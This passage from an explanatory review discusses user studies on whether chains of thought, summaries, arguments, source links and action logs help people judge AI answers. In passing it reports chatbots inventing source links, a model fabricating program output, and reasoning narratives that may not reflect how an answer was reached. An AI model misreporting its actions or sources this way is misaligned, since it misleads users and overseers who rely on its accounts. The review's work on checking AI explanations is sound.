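The average combines very different scores for different models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's working and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. How well people can follow a chain of thought therefore depends partly on which model wrote it.

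In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan what to work out first instead of stating the distance. Deleting a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that restates the distance, did not change the target, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the problem.

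This example also shows a limit of the test. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing even though the model needs the fact. The "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but perhaps not its answer of 540 metres. Participants misjudged how one sentence led to the next, which is not quite the same as misjudging why the model answered 540. Levy and colleagues present the ability they tested as necessary for reading the text as an explanation, but someone who failed their test could still have followed the arithmetic.

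### Accepting right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge answers they can't work out for themselves. High-school graduates saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries of the reasoning, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments about each answer afterwards.

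| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

In the paper's results, the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People made the correct judgement 60% of the time with it, the same as with arguments for and against, and 54% of the time with the answer alone. These results don't support the abstract's claim that chains of thought are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That description fits the one-sided arguments better,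 because people who read them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so differences of up to about 14 points between rates could easily be due to chance. The summaries, which are closest to what the largest companies show, had no clear effect.

The best display also depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, it was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the share of correct judgements with the full chain of thought would be

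0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 46% = 72%

With arguments for and against, it would be 66%. A user who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time but would also accept every mistake.

The ratings in the last column show that people's feeling of understanding can be a poor match for what a text explains. People rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model wrote them after the answer. They gave the lowest rating to the full chain of thought, the only text DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working towards its answer.

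People also relied too much on whether the chain of thought seemed helpful, which was only weak evidence that the answer was right. They accepted 87% of the answers when it seemed helpful and 36% when it didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44% in the second.

### Judging the reasoning or agreeing with the conclusion

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice errors in a model's reasoning. Its 800 participants each saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the system's step-by-step reasoning. For some participants, the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants first answered whether the reasoning contained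 an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (correlation 0.82). Park and colleagues conclude that trust reflected agreement with the verdict more than the quality of the reasoning. But the planted errors lowered both ratings, which would produce some of this correlation even if everyone had read carefully. People can also reasonably trust a system with moral questions if it shares their moral views, since these questions often have no agreed answer.

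The results suggest that readers do judge the reasoning when they notice an error in it. Participants who spotted a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed one gave an average rating of 3.12, close to the rating for reasoning with no planted error.

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. About one participant in six reported an error even when the researchers had planted none, so the 39% probably includes some false alarms. Participants could see contradictions in the text and compare invented details with the picture, but they could notice a missing step only by thinking of it themselves. Some may have thought the step too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the reasoning of six current models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations.

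Confident wording made people less alert to errors, which they reported in 41% of the explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50% of those with phrases such as "it seems". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. In a smaller online experiment with 68 people, correct reasoning and confident wording both made participants more willing to follow an AI system's advice. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference. Changing when the text appears is therefore unlikely to make readers more critical of it.

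### Search steps in four interfaces

Displays of search steps are meant to correct a different kind of error, about where the information in an answer comes from. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025), 16 people used four versions of a chatbot that searched the web, for tasks that included finding a substitute for an ingredient and identifying a mushroom. Each version added one item to what the previous one showed.

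| Version | New item below the answer | What the researchers wanted it to convey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | Links to sources | The chatbot searches the web |
| 3 | The search query, rewritten from the user's message and the chat so far | The chatbot uses earlier messages |
| 4 | A yes-or-no answer to "Is response in source documents?" | What counts as a successful answer |

Most participants could already describe such systems in outline, as models trained on large amounts of internet text that produce a likely answer, but few could use this to explain a particular reply. One said that the chatbot calculates the next word from its training data, then described it as finding suitable resources in a database. The first description is a structural mental model and broadly correct, but it was too abstract to help the participant explain a single search.

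Participants noticed the links more than anything else and often opened them, but most did not conclude from them that the chatbot had searched the web. The three who did already knew that chatbots could search. Others had used chatbots that invented links or added them after writing the answer. Their doubt was reasonable, because a link under an answer doesn't show whether the chatbot found the page before or after writing, or made it up.

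People used the rewritten queries to repeat or continue the search in an ordinary search engine, but did not learn from them that the chatbot was using earlier messages. In two cases, seeing the query and the links together helped a participant realise that the chatbot had searched the web.

The displays were better at exposing faults in individual answers. One participant opened a link during the mushroom task, found that the page had nothing to do with mushrooms, and wanted to check all the other links. The link corrected the participant's view of that answer but did not explain how the chatbot worked. Only one participant mentioned checking less carefully by the end.

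Average satisfaction was 5.0 out of 7 for the first version, and 4.6, 3.4 and 4.3 for the next three. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the extra information made people more aware of the chatbot's mistakes. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or growing disappointment could also explain the decline. The chatbot's answers also varied between participants. The researchers conclude that showing this information mainly helps people whose mental models are already fairly complete. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of technically experienced people in the researchers' own network.

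### What users want to know about an agentic chatbot

An agentic chatbot decides for itself which steps to take, such as which sources to search and in what order, so its users have more to understand. The blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises the study *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, in which 24 employees of an international technology company used such a chatbot to find information. Seventeen described it in terms of search, and nine mentioned language models or similar ideas. They seem to have applied a mental model from a familiar product, as Hoefer's calendar users did.

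Comparing a chatbot to a search engine helps explain where its information comes from, but it leaves out the step where the language model writes the answer and may add or distort something. The participants were highly confident in some wrong answers, and many judged answers by simple features such as length instead of the credibility of their sources.

They wanted to know how the chatbot found its sources and decided which to prefer. The study recommended showing which sources the chatbot had checked and which it had used in the final answer. This distinction matters because a long list of pages can make an answer look well researched even if it depends on only one of them.

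Sixteen of the 24 participants wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details that the chatbot already provided. So asking users whether they want an explanation overestimates how many will read it. The other five may have overlooked the details, or wanted them only when an answer seemed wrong.

Agents that carry out tasks for users create a further problem, because people may form their mental models only after seeing the result. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that first-time users did this because the system lacked clear cues. Some described only the first step of a task, intending to continue, while the agent treated that step as the whole task. A list of completed steps would reveal this misunderstanding too late, but a plan shown before the agent started could reveal it in time for the user to correct it, provided the agent then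 followed the plan.

### A log of actions and a narrative of thought

A log records what a system did, such as the searches it ran and the files it opened. A narrative describes how it supposedly reached its conclusion. The two can look alike on the screen, but users can check them in different ways. Suppose a chatbot identifies a mushroom as edible and shows these four lines:

| Line on the screen | What the user can check | What remains unknown |
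|---|---|---|
| Searched for "white mushroom Italy" | Whether the same search finds similar pages | Whether a better search would have found a warning |
| Opened three pages, with links | Whether the pages exist and are relevant | Whether the answer relied on them |
| Answer matches the sources: yes | Whether the pages support the answer | Whether the pages are right |
| "I compared the gills and ruled out the poisonous species" | Whether the gills do rule it out | Whether any such comparison affected the answer |

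The last line is a narrative, and the user can check only whether its argument holds. Someone with a field guide could confirm that the gills rule out the poisonous species, which would be a good reason to accept the answer. They still couldn't tell whether the chatbot had reached its answer that way or had agreed with their own guess. The argument may be all they need to judge a single answer, but to predict how the chatbot will handle the next mushroom, they need to know what its answers depend on.

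A log is reliable only if the product's software records each action as it happens. A language model's statement that it has searched the web or run a program is no better evidence than the rest of its reply, as the invented program output in O'Brien and colleagues' study showed. Users have difficulty telling recorded actions from the model's own account when an interface shows both in the same typeface.

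Even an accurate log helps only people who use it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support. A study that combined an online experiment and a field study found that people who checked answers through the chatbot's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked its sources. The people who used explanations also found the process smoother, so the more convenient check may be the one that relies on the chatbot's own text.

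A log has a clear advantage in correcting errors about what a system can access. The programmer in the example from Sanchez and colleagues, who assumed that an AI agent could not open private files, would see those files in a list of everything the agent had read. The programmer could understand the entry without knowing anything about language models, and the list would correct the mistake even if the agent never mentioned the files in its reasoning. But the files would appear in the list only after the agent had read them, so preventing the disclosure would require asking for permission first.

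A complete log can also show which steps the chatbot didn't take. If a chatbot presents an answer as the latest news and the log contains no search, the user knows that the answer came from the model's training or from earlier text in the conversation. A chain of thought can't rule out a step in this way, because a step that it doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer. But Park and colleagues found that people often fail to notice a missing step, so stating "No web search" might work better than leaving the list empty.
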